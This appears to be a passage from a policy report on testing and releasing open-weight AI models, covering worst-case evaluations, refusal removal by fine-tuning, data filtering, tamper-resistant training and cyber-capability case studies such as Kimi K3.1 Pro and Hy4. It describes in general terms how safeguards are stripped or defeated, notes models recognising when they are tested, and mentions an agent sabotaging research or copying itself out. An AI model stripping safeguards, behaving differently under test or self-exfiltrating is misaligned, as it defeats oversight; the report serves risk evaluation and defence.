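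Tse and colleagues instead base the amount of testing on how an open model compares with the best closed ones. They recommend the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed models, standard tests for those that match them, and lighter measures for those well below. But closed models improve too, so a model seven months behind might get only light testing today, although it would have been among the world's best at hacking seven months ago. Tse and colleagues partly allow for this by asking developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend should change their threshold for release.

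A model can also add risk without being more capable than its predecessors. AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on tasks that both solved every time. At advertised prices, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make about 45 times as many attempts with DeepSeek. Thinking Machines, an American company, takes a similar view in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. It released its Inkling models after concluding that they probably added no material risk beyond that from existing open models. But it calls a finding of no new dangerous capability "important but not sufficient", and it also asked whether the models made existing capabilities easier to use.

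### Capabilities that appear after release

In the example, testing misses 40% of flaws. With L = 12, the missed flaws cause an average harm of 24 in the open model and 1 in the closed one. Better tests would find some of these flaws, but no test can find a capability that nobody yet knows how to draw out. A published model's weights don't change, but people can get more out of them by writing better software around the model, letting it work for longer or fine-tuning it on new data.

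According to a summary of *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, GPT-5.3 Codex was first tested with a limit on how much text it could process, and it succeeded half the time on hacking tasks that take human experts 3.1 hours. When the researchers reran its failures with a limit of 10 million tokens, the figure rose to 10.5 hours. An evaluator who stopped at the lower limit would have underestimated the model by a factor of three. Anyone with a copy of an open model can raise the limit in the same way whenever computing gets cheaper.

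A more recent example is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had reviewed for security before publishing it in August. On 29 October, Epoch reported that the model could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks. Mozilla publishes fixes in the browser's public code before the update reaches users, and an attacker can work backwards from a fix to the flaw. GLM-5.3 did this for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, and produced attacks that need only one click from the victim. Z.ai may have known that its model could do this. If it did not, the main remedy left was for browser makers to deliver updates faster.

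This is one reason Tse and colleagues want lower danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones, because the margin has to cover what people may extract later. It also weakens the argument for waiting. Arrow and Fisher's planner learns the land's value by letting time pass, but much of what people know about AI models comes from large numbers of outsiders using them. A developer that keeps its weights private for another three months may therefore learn less than the public would in three days of using the model.

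### What delay costs

Each month of delay means lost research as well as lost sales for the developer. Thinking Machines points out that researchers know how shallow trained refusals are only because they could study open weights directly. They found, for example, that a model's refusals depend largely on the first few words of its answer. Researchers outside the developer can't make similar discoveries about a new model until they have its weights.

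Defenders lose time as well. The winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software vulnerabilities. People disagree about how much open weights help defenders, though. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, interviewed for the same article, considers this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

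If attackers adapt faster than defenders, delaying a release helps in a way that Fisher's account leaves out, because defenders can use the time even if the developer learns nothing. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a preparation window, in which people with access to the best closed models can repair systems before similar skills become available without safeguards. Publishing the weights a month later lengthens that window by a month, which helps only if organisations use the time.

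Delaying an irreversible release can also do permanent harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, notes in its guidance on such decisions that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too. A start-up may run out of money while it waits for test results, and good results would then come too late to save it. Delay also shortens the time a model spends in the lead. If another model overtakes it 83 days after its planned release date, as K2.6 overtook K2.5, a month of testing takes away more than a third of that time.

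Developers can reduce the loss from waiting by giving people some access during the tests. If an API or a hosted fine-tuning service provides half the benefits of the weights, the monthly loss in the example falls from 10 to 5 and the longest justified wait doubles, to 7.2 months with L = 12. Thinking Machines recommends staged access, starting with monitored access for small groups, but warns that the stages must move quickly enough for defenders' lessons to stay relevant. Some users gain nothing from a preview, such as a hospital that needs the weights because it may not send patient records to an outside company.

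The same wait hurts small developers most. A large company has income from other products and a testing staff, while a university group or a start-up with one model may have neither, and a thorough test costs them just as much. Thinking Machines brought in four outside organisations to test Inkling, which few university groups could arrange. Uniform testing rules could therefore drive out the less well-funded developers whose participation NTIA counted among the main benefits of open weights. Limiting long tests to models that might extend what open models can do would spare most small developers. Public institutes could also pay for the tests. AISI already evaluates leading open models at its own expense, though it planned to run its full comparison on Kimi K3 only after Moonshot had published the weights.

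## What tests of an open-weight model must cover

The release calculation in the previous section used a fixed chance that testing would find a dangerous flaw, but that chance depends on which version of the model evaluators test. Other people can modify the model after it is uploaded, and someone who wants to use it for harm has good reason to do so.

### Why testing the shipped model is not enough

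Open-weight developers have usually reported how often their models refuse unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that these refusal rates describe only the released version of a model, which a determined attacker would modify. All five researchers worked at OpenAI, and their findings contributed to the company's decision to publish gpt-oss-120b.

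A test of the shipped model can greatly understate what the model can do once modified. On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After the researchers trained away the refusals and trained the model further in biology and web research, it scored above the level of human experts, which they put at about 20%.

Refusals are easy to remove, as the thousands of altered models already in circulation show. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a few dozen training examples are enough to undo even current tamper-resistance methods within minutes. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on common, harmless data can also weaken refusals by accident.

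*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, measures the "safety gap", which is the difference in dangerous capabilities between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them. In two model families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, with sizes from half a billion to 405 billion weights, the gap widened as the models grew. Testing whether a model refuses harmful requests is therefore a worse guide to what it could do without safeguards when the model is more capable.

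People can also extend what a model can do by giving it a web browser or a command line, letting it try a task hundreds of times, or training it on examples from one field. A host's filters and monitoring don't apply to a copy on a private server, so a test that includes the developer's filters measures protection that a downloader won't have.

### Defining a worst-case evaluation

A worst-case evaluation is a test of what a model can do after the changes a capable misuser could make to it. The evaluator first has to describe that misuser: how skilled they are, how much they can spend, what data they can get and how long they have. Together these determine a set M of changes the misuser could make, which includes adding tools and making repeated attempts as well as altering the weights. If S(m) is the model's score after change m, its worst-case score is:

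W = the highest S(m) for any m in M

M also includes leaving the model unchanged, so W is never lower than the shipped version's score.

The evaluator then tries to reach W. They remove the model's refusals and check that its general ability has survived, because a damaged model would look harmless. They train it on tasks from the field they are worried about, give it suitable tools, and test it on tasks it was not trained on. They stop when further effort no longer raises the score or when the misuser's budget would have run out.

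The test estimates how capable a particular attacker, such as a team with a million dollars, could make the model. The evaluator can compare that capability with a fixed danger threshold and with what the same team could do using models that are already public.

No evaluator can try everything in M, so the best score an evaluator reaches through simulated tampering is only a lower bound on what an attacker with more money or a better idea could reach. Tse and colleagues write that simulated tampering gives tighter upper bounds on a model's worst-case behaviour, but this holds only for attackers weaker than the evaluator.

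Small changes in how a test describes the attacker can greatly change its result. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of completing an attack on each independent attempt. An attacker succeeds about 10% of the time with five attempts and about 87% of the time with a hundred. An evaluator who allows only five attempts may report that the model is nearly useless for the task.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

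OpenAI's study from August 2025 appears to be the first detailed public example of such a test. In it, Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows how to train models, can collect specialist data and can spend at least a million dollars on computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They specified no deadline for the attacker. They used OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods, which few real attackers would have.

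The researchers worked on a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss-120b. They first trained the model by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% without lowering its general scores. For biology, they trained it to research questions on the web and gave it a mixture of public and private data. This included exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, where early tests had shown the largest gap between the model and human experts. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a command line and web access, but the researchers blocked sites that contained the solutions.

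They compared the result with three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which the company's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. In biology, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats. The biology tests used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests.

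| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical biology knowledge | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab protocols | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Four outside biology tests, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
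| Professional hacking challenges | Lower | No comparison |
| Simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | No comparison |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run the four outside tests. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for these tests, so the comparison included only one of the three open models, DeepSeek's.

The biology training clearly worked, although the model remained worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. The hacking training made hardly any difference, and the small gain on professional challenges was within the margin of error. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals didn't help. It also seldom used the web, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures happened because the model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools or gave up on good approaches too early, and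 had little to do with hacking knowledge.

Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching a copy of the software for flaws, but so many failures on a live network would probably attract attention.

These hacking results are from mid-2025. Open models have since become much better at hacking, as AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 showed, so the same study run now might well produce more worrying results. The researchers expected that even small open models could reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

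OpenAI asked outside experts to review the method before release. One was METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which worked under a nondisclosure agreement. METR (2025) reports that OpenAI considered only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI counts nine as adopted and METR counts eight. After METR asked for further checks on the test of protocol errors, OpenAI switched to a corrected version and reran all the models, because the earlier version had overstated their performance. The review also led OpenAI to add the exercises in finding mistakes to the training data.

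METR remained concerned about where OpenAI sets the threshold for rating a model High. The closed model o3 had scored above the expert level on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, falling short only on the one about protocol errors. A High rating could thus depend largely on one test, yet OpenAI has not published the scores that would cross the threshold. The company told METR that it had fixed internal thresholds in advance, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them.

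METR also wasn't asked to consider attackers with more resources than the study assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and publishes the new weights, which other people then misuse. This is a serious omission for an open model, because those people would need neither the start-up's money nor its skill.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either field, even after retraining. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. OpenAI therefore published the weights, although the researchers thought the release might add a small amount of new biological capability.

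### Meta's comparison with other open models

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes an approach that takes less work. Code World Model is an open-weight programming model with 32 billion weights. Meta compared it with three open models, Qwen3-Coder, Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b, and argued that the model was safe to release because it was generally no more capable than those three.

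In the hacking tests, each model had ten 15-minute attempts at every challenge. Code World Model solved 10 of 40 professional challenges, while the other three solved between 7 and 11. None of the four fully broke into any of ten practice machines. On a test of virology troubleshooting, Code World Model scored 23.8%, compared with 40.7% for gpt-oss-120b and 22% for human experts. Meta's case therefore depends on its model being weaker than other models, not on it lacking expert-level knowledge.

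Meta did not retrain the model for misuse. It assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. Critics objected that this assumption makes little sense for open weights, because one expert can retrain the model and publish the result for everyone else.

Meta acknowledges that in some hacking tasks the models described how to solve the challenge in general terms instead of attempting it, possibly because of their safety training. A fuller assessment would have included training the models out of this behaviour, which Meta says it plans to do in future.

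The omission matters because retraining may help one model more than another. Suppose a new model scores 40 as shipped and 60 after retraining, while an older public model scores 45 and 50. The new model is 5 points behind if both are tested as shipped, but 10 points ahead if both are retrained. OpenAI compared a retrained new model mostly with older ones that it had not retrained. In this example, that method would show a lead of 15 points, which exaggerates the added risk but errs on the side of caution.

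Such a reversal seems unlikely for Code World Model, which trailed at least one of the other models on nearly every test, often by a wide margin. But Meta had no measurements of retrained models, so it could not rule one out.

### How few developers run suitable tests

*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, by Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) for RAND, an American research organisation, argues that most evaluation practices were made for closed models and miss the risks that come with open weights. It proposes "proportional evaluation", with four practices numbered PE1 to PE4. The researchers used these to review the open models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. Only one of 37 model families met all four practices in full, and most met none of them.

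That is strong evidence that suitable testing is rare, but weaker evidence of how much danger resulted. The headline figure counts every model family equally, and a small model that can do little harm may not need an expensive evaluation. Gaps in testing the most capable models would be more worrying.

There is some evidence that safeguards are missing there too. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) lists GLM-4.6, which it classes as Z.ai's frontier model, as released without tamper-resistant safeguards. It lists Alibaba's Qwen3 family the same way, but does not class it as frontier. The indicator covers protection rather than testing, but a test of the shipped version is least informative for models without such protection.

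### Two frameworks from 2026

Two documents from 2026 were written to make these decisions more systematic. The framework by Tse and colleagues at Concordia AI and Z.ai is meant to help a developer decide whether and how to release a model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, a master's project by James Q. Zhang at Tsinghua University published in August, helps an evaluator decide which attacker a test should simulate.

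Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society can withstand the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the risk from the first three exceeds what society can absorb. The developer then places it in one of three zones:

| Zone | Condition | Release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, including for versions without safeguards | Publish the weights |
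| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with further measures by developers and hosting platforms | Restrict access or release in stages |
| Red | The model crosses a red line, such as one for biological or cyber risk | Suspend the release and evaluate again |

The condition for green requires worst-case evaluation, because a developer can't know whether modified versions of a model are acceptable without making and testing some. The framework also calls for developers to retest the affected parts after any material change in the training data, methods, tools or form of release. A developer that adds a round of post-training to an older model could not rely on the old results alone.

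The yellow zone is harder to apply. Its options include access for vetted researchers and hosting the model on an API while the developer considers releasing the weights. These measures control the risk only while the weights stay private. If the developer later publishes them, the delay will only have postponed the problem unless something else has changed, such as the model itself or the world's defences.

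The framework relies on an overall judgement and sets no separate pass mark for each of its four considerations. This makes it flexible, but two developers could reasonably put the same model in different zones. Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework, also has to make these judgements about its own products. The Next Web reported that an outside evaluation of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 found it far behind leading closed models on safety. This doesn't show that Z.ai broke its own rules, because GLM-5.2 came out before the framework. Z.ai's later releases will be a fairer test of whether it follows them.

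Zhang starts from the problem that the same score on the same test can mean different things, depending on whom the study simulates. OpenAI's study simulated a team with a million dollars and advanced training methods, while Meta's simulated an amateur who doesn't change the weights.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes describing every attacker by six attributes: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment and other infrastructure, money, and time. Evaluators would write the profile before the test, as medical researchers register the design of a trial in advance. This would stop them from redefining the attacker after an awkward result. They would also use the profile to make practical choices, such as whether five or a hundred attempts is more realistic.

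Zhang surveyed the safety policies of twelve developers and found little agreement on what kind of attacker to consider. Magic describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others refer to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no attacker. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely not published such descriptions, although they have the least control over their models after release.

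The two approaches are compatible, but a precise attacker profile can mislead. An evaluator might describe a poor, unskilled attacker in detail, test only what that person could do alone, and repeat Meta's mistake. Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups, from ordinary users to actors with resources comparable to a developer's, and stress that the groups interact. For an open model, the profile of the weakest attacker therefore has to include whatever stronger attackers are likely to share.

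### What a reassuring result can prove

A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the evaluators failed to draw it out. Language models scored so low on Meta's CyberSecEval 2, an earlier set of hacking tests, that the company thought them unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defence in their current state. When other researchers let models reason step by step and use tools, the score on one of the tests rose from 5% to 100%. Wallace and colleagues list similar gaps in their own study. They used simple tools and limited training data, and did not try restoring the biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of pre-training. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes it harder to know whether they are behaving as they would elsewhere.

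Thorough tests are expensive because the evaluator has to spend about as much as the attacker they simulate. Comparing the model fairly with those already available costs several times more, since the evaluator should retrain those too. Even OpenAI said it lacked the capacity to do this for every comparison model. Smaller developers can at least remove the model's refusals and add common tools, and FAR.AI has published its toolkit for measuring the safety gap. These developers would need outside help for the rest. The UK AI Security Institute recommends audits with full access to the weights, which would let a better-equipped organisation do the retraining.

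It is also unclear what score should stop a release. Tse and colleagues write that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specific to open-weight models, and their own framework describes how to judge risk but gives no numerical threshold. Setting one is difficult partly because most tests measure the model alone, whereas OpenAI's threshold for biology concerns what a novice can do with a model's help. Trials with people come closer to measuring that. In one from March 2026, which Zhang describes, novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices who had only internet search. The results of such trials depend on who takes part and how long they have, and the trials still measure success at tasks rather than at building a weapon.

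A model can fail every task in a small test through bad luck. OpenAI's models solved none of five simulated networks without hints, but a model able to solve 45% of all such networks would still fail on all five randomly chosen ones about one time in twenty. On Meta's practice machines, there were ten failures out of ten, a result that a model able to solve 26% of such machines would also produce about one time in twenty. How the models failed is more informative than the number of failures. In OpenAI's study, they often struggled with basic matters such as managing their time.

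David Krueger, a machine learning professor, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A negative result can still support the narrower claim that a team with certain skills, money, data and time failed to make the model dangerous. This is good evidence that weaker attackers, working alone with the methods available at the time, would also fail.

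The narrower claim may not be enough for the most capable models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that in the same month, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could still release the model and monitor how people used it, but an open-weight developer with the same result would have to decide whether to publish without being able to monitor use.

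## What can be seen and changed at each stage of training

Worst-case tests need a finished or nearly finished model, and by that stage the developer's choice of training data is very hard to undo. An evaluator who starts earlier has less to test but can ask for bigger changes.

### From the data plan to the final candidate

| Stage | What an evaluator could inspect | How well this predicts the finished model | Remedies still open |
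|---|---|---|---|
| Data plan | Data sources, filtering rules, samples of what the filter keeps and removes, planned training compute | Roughly for general ability, better for topics the model will know little about | All of them, including different data, a smaller run or no run |
| Pre-training checkpoints | Knowledge tests on saved weights, trends between checkpoints | Fairly well for knowledge, poorly for long practical tasks | Changing the remaining data, going back to an earlier checkpoint, stopping |
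| Post-training | Training examples, reinforcement learning tasks, tests of practical skill | Well, if little training remains | Dropping tasks, repeating the round, adding refusals or resistance to tampering |
| Final candidate | All of the above, plus full worst-case tests | Best, but only for this version and for methods known at the time | More refusals, warnings to defenders, delay, API access only, withholding the weights |

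Before pre-training, an evaluator can test the data filter by labeling a sample of documents by hand, then counting how many dangerous ones the filter kept and how many harmless ones it removed. Predicting what the finished model will be able to do is harder because, as Casper and colleagues write, there is still no practical theory for predicting a leading model's abilities from its training data. The developer can get some evidence by training two small models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and comparing them before paying for the large run.

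Checkpoints from pre-training show what a model has learned, since models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage. A raw checkpoint continues text and doesn't reliably follow instructions, so evaluators usually fine-tune a copy briefly before testing it. If the tests find dangerous knowledge, the developer can clean the data for the rest of the run, but Casper and colleagues report that knowledge is difficult to remove once a model has learned it. The reliable remedy is to go back to a checkpoint from before the model was trained on the material. If the material was spread evenly through the data, no such checkpoint exists and the developer has to start again. In a run costing $200 million, starting again wastes $50 million a quarter of the way through and the whole $200 million at the end.

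Much of post-training takes place in reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where the model attempts tasks and a program scores the results. One environment might contain flawed software and reward the model for breaking into it. Evaluators can review these tasks more easily than trillions of words of text, because the purpose of a task is often plain from what it rewards.

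Post-training can also change a model so much that earlier tests become a poor guide. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The new model was so much better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that Z.ai held back the weights for safety testing. Even an evaluator who had studied every checkpoint of GLM-5.2 would have needed to test GLM-5.3.

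Developers can test the final candidate more easily than any earlier version, but its problems are the hardest to fix. In its survey of safeguards for open models, the UK AI Security Institute singles out training data curation and audits with full access to the model as especially important. Curation has to happen before or during training, while a full audit comes near the end. If the audit shows that curation failed, the developer has to choose between repeating expensive training, withholding the model, and relying on weaker safeguards.

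### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Data filtering means removing documents on a dangerous topic so that the model never learns from them. An attacker then gains little by removing the model's refusals, and has to find the missing material and teach it to the model.

The main public test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. To save computing power, they first searched for suspicious terms, then used a small language model to check the documents containing them. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. The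 filter also removed many harmless documents, though the researchers observed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on text about biological threats, as an attacker might. The models still resisted this attack after 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, roughly as much text as two or three thousand books. The UK AI Security Institute says filtering is more than ten times as effective against this kind of attack as defences added after training.

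A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information supplied after training. If a user pastes in the missing documents, or connects the model to a search tool that finds them, it can read and apply them like any other text. Filtering therefore protects best against people who don't know what to look for or can't get it, and protects less when the information is public and easy to find. For example, GLM-5.3 could produce attacks on Firefox by reading Mozilla's published fixes, so it did not need to have memorised them.

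The study also leaves open how well filtering works at the scale of today's leading models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and larger models may learn more from the few dangerous documents that slip through. The researchers tested knowledge related to biological threats, not the ability to make a weapon. Casper and colleagues describe mixed results elsewhere. Removing a whole field of science or engineering seems to produce durable ignorance, while removing a niche topic or examples of bad behaviour doesn't. The filtering that OpenAI applied to gpt-oss appears to have been ineffective. A developer may not find out that its filter failed until the end of a long training run.

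### Training a model to resist tampering

After training a model, a developer can try to make its weights harder to misuse. One approach is to attack a copy of the model by fine-tuning it on harmful material, measure how much harmful ability the copy gains, and adjust the original so that the same attack would achieve less. The developer repeats this many times with different attacks.

Let θ be the model's weights, C(θ) its error on ordinary tasks, and a(θ) the weights after an attack a. If H measures harmful ability, the developer looks for weights that minimise:

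C(θ) + λ × the average of H(a(θ)) over the rehearsed attacks

The number λ sets how much ordinary performance the developer is willing to give up for resistance.

The average covers only attacks that the developer rehearsed, but a real attacker can choose others, train for longer, or try several methods and keep the best. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined published defences of this type and found that small changes to the attack could defeat them. In one case, shuffling the order of the training examples was enough. They warned that the original tests could make such defences look more durable than they were.

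Results have not improved much since. A few dozen examples can undo current methods, while the filtered models withstood hundreds of millions of tokens. In 2026 Casper and colleagues still listed tamper-resistant training among the field's open problems, with the modest goal of making harmful fine-tuning too much work to be worthwhile.

Even that goal is hard to meet for a published model, because one attacker who defeats the protection can upload the result for everyone. Tamper resistance might delay attackers, and its main practical advantage over filtering is that a developer can add it late in training. On present evidence, though, it is a poor substitute for keeping the knowledge out of the model.

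### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Filtering is harder for hacking than for biology, because the same knowledge helps both attackers and defenders, and much of it comes from learning to program well. Casper and colleagues called it an open question whether filtering could limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones. Moonshot tried filtering for hacking on one of the largest open-weight models in the world.

While turning K3 into K3.1 Pro, Moonshot found cyber-related text and vulnerability-research tasks in its mid-training data and reinforcement learning environments, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Mid-training is a stage between pre-training and post-training in which the developer continues training on selected material. Moonshot removed the text and tasks from both the data and the environments and kept its general programming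 data.

The released model scored 81.0% on xdev-bench-hard, the company's internal hacking test, while the unrestricted version scored 90.5%. The filtering therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%.

The effect of filtering looks smaller when the new model is compared with the older one, K3. Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, reports in the newsletter *AI Under Heaven* that K3 scored 33 on the same test. The new training would have added 57.5 points without filtering and added 48 with it, so filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot's team concluded that better general programming data had also raised the model's hacking skills. Colville infers that filtering slows such gains but can't stop them while general programming ability keeps improving.

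That inference seems right for the kind of filtering Moonshot did, but the case is weaker evidence about filtering from the start. Moonshot started from a model that had already learned about hacking, whereas *Deep Ignorance* filtered the data before the model learned anything. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on hacking with a model of K3's size, and few developers could afford one, because a run costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

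Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", The Indian Express reported. Readers can compare that aim with the company's published scores, which IT之家 reproduced. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets through the steps towards a working exploit, and ExploitGym also tests exploitation.

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | xdev-bench-hard |
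|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 32 | – | 33 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4 | 15.0 | 57.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | – | – | 85.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 74.7 | 20.7 | 81.0 |
| K3.1 Pro without restrictions | – | – | 90.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (closed) | 83.0 | 30.4 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 91.0 | 34.5 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 100 | 42.4 | – |

K3's ExploitBench score comes from a test by CAISI, so part of the large jump to 74.7 may reflect differences in how the two organisations ran the benchmark.

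By these figures, Moonshot met its aim, since three closed models outperform K3.1 Pro on both external benchmarks. ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026) reports that Moonshot concedes the model can still find security flaws, but says it is worse at this than other advanced models.

However, the "absolute frontier" comparison measures an open model against closed ones, whose developers can monitor users and refuse requests, while the release most affects people who previously had only weaker open models. On ExploitBench, K3.1 Pro is 20 points ahead of GLM-5.3. Colville reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator, found that K3.1 Pro scored higher on cybersecurity than any other open-weight model and refused none of the questions on safety grounds. He adds that the closed model Mythos 5 is only three points ahead on one key benchmark.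 Moonshot responds that defenders benefit too, and that publishing the weights keeps such tools from being concentrated in a few proprietary systems.

The 81.0% figure is also the wrong one to use for people who plan to modify the model, because they can try to put the missing training back. The 90.5% figure is a rough estimate of what Moonshot's own engineers could reach that way. Less well-equipped attackers would probably fall short of it, but they could still benefit from recovering part of the 9.5-point difference.

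### What outsiders could check in time

In the twelve days between the model's launch and the day Moonshot published the weights, outsiders could check some of the company's claims through its API. They could run their own hacking tests, compare the results with those for closed models, and count refusals. This was enough to show that the model was strong. Colville writes that Moonshot published the weights despite Artificial Analysis's rating.

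Outside testers could not verify the claim that filtering had made a difference, because Moonshot did not release the test or the unrestricted version. They also could not learn from the API which documents and tasks Moonshot had removed, or how many similar ones it had missed. They could not test how much retraining would bring back the lost ability until the weights were public.

An evaluator could have checked all of this before the launch by querying both versions on Moonshot's servers, inspecting a sample of the removed data, and retraining the restricted version on hacking tasks to see how quickly it caught up with the unrestricted one. The weights could have stayed with Moonshot, but Moonshot would have had to give the evaluator access while the unrestricted version still existed and there was time to repeat a stage of training.

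### Tencent's Hy4

A second Chinese developer took a similar approach less than two weeks later. On 4 November Tencent launched Hy4. It had limited the model's cybersecurity training to defensive uses such as identifying and fixing software flaws, according to Sunil and Baptista's Reuters report, *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. According to another version of the story, Tencent filtered out exploit development, reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses).

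The skills on the list are hard to separate into attack and defence. Security teams use reverse engineering to study malicious software, and companies routinely buy penetration testing to protect themselves, so Hy4 may be less useful to some defenders. Tencent kept the model's ability to identify flaws, but that is also the first step of many attacks.

Tencent's own specialists tested Hy4 and found no sign that it posed higher risks in helping people break into software. They also judged that it could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier. Moonshot gave figures for a restricted and an unrestricted version, but the Reuters accounts of Hy4 contain no such comparison. It is therefore hard to say how much of the hacking result comes from filtering and how much from Hy4 being less capable at hacking even without it.

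Sunil and Baptista report that Tencent planned to publish the weights later, together with a report on its safety testing. This is better than releasing everything on launch day, but it gives outsiders no chance to question the report's methods before the weights are released. Tencent could easily fix this by publishing the report a few weeks before the weights.

Other Chinese developers may follow. According to Colville, a DeepSeek researcher said at a conference in early November that the company was looking into restricting some of its models' capabilities. Ding and Anderson connect the recent restrictions to a government proposal to ban exports of AI tools for attack, so safety may not be the only motive. They also quote Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, who considers removing attack material a good balance between cost and effectiveness but "not perfect".

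### Testing before the developer uses the model

METR argues that testing just before public release is too late for any powerful model, open or closed, because harm can occur while the model is still inside the company. Thieves may steal the weights, employees may misuse the model in secret, and an AI agent with unintended goals may sabotage research or try to copy itself to outside computers.

METR also points out that training is harder to reverse than deployment. A company can end the risks from using a model by switching off its public API or stopping staff from using it. But as long as the trained weights exist, someone can steal them, even if the company never trains or uses the model again. METR therefore wants developers to forecast what their next models will be able to do and to avoid building any that they can't handle safely. It says they should at least test a model for dangerous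 capabilities before using it widely inside the company.

The theft argument is weaker for a company that plans to give its weights away, but it may still decide to withhold or retrain the model, and a theft would make that decision pointless. Moonshot, for example, made an unrestricted version of K3.1 Pro that was better at hacking than the model it was willing to publish, and then had to keep the unrestricted version secure.

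There are serious practical objections to testing this early. Checkpoint scores are noisy. If two checkpoints can each solve half of all possible tasks and an evaluator gives each one 100 independent tasks, their scores will differ by ten points or more about 18% of the time, which someone could easily mistake for a trend. Scores also tend to rise late in pre-training, when developers make smaller adjustments to the weights and often switch to better data, so extending a straight line from the early results can underestimate the final score.

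Checkpoint results are also commercially sensitive. A rival could use a series of them to estimate how strong the next model will be and roughly when it will be released. Details of the data or training tasks would reveal methods that stay secret even after the weights are public. People may also misread the results. A company could cite a low score from halfway through training as proof of safety, and a high score on one narrow test could cause alarm about a version of the model that will never be released.

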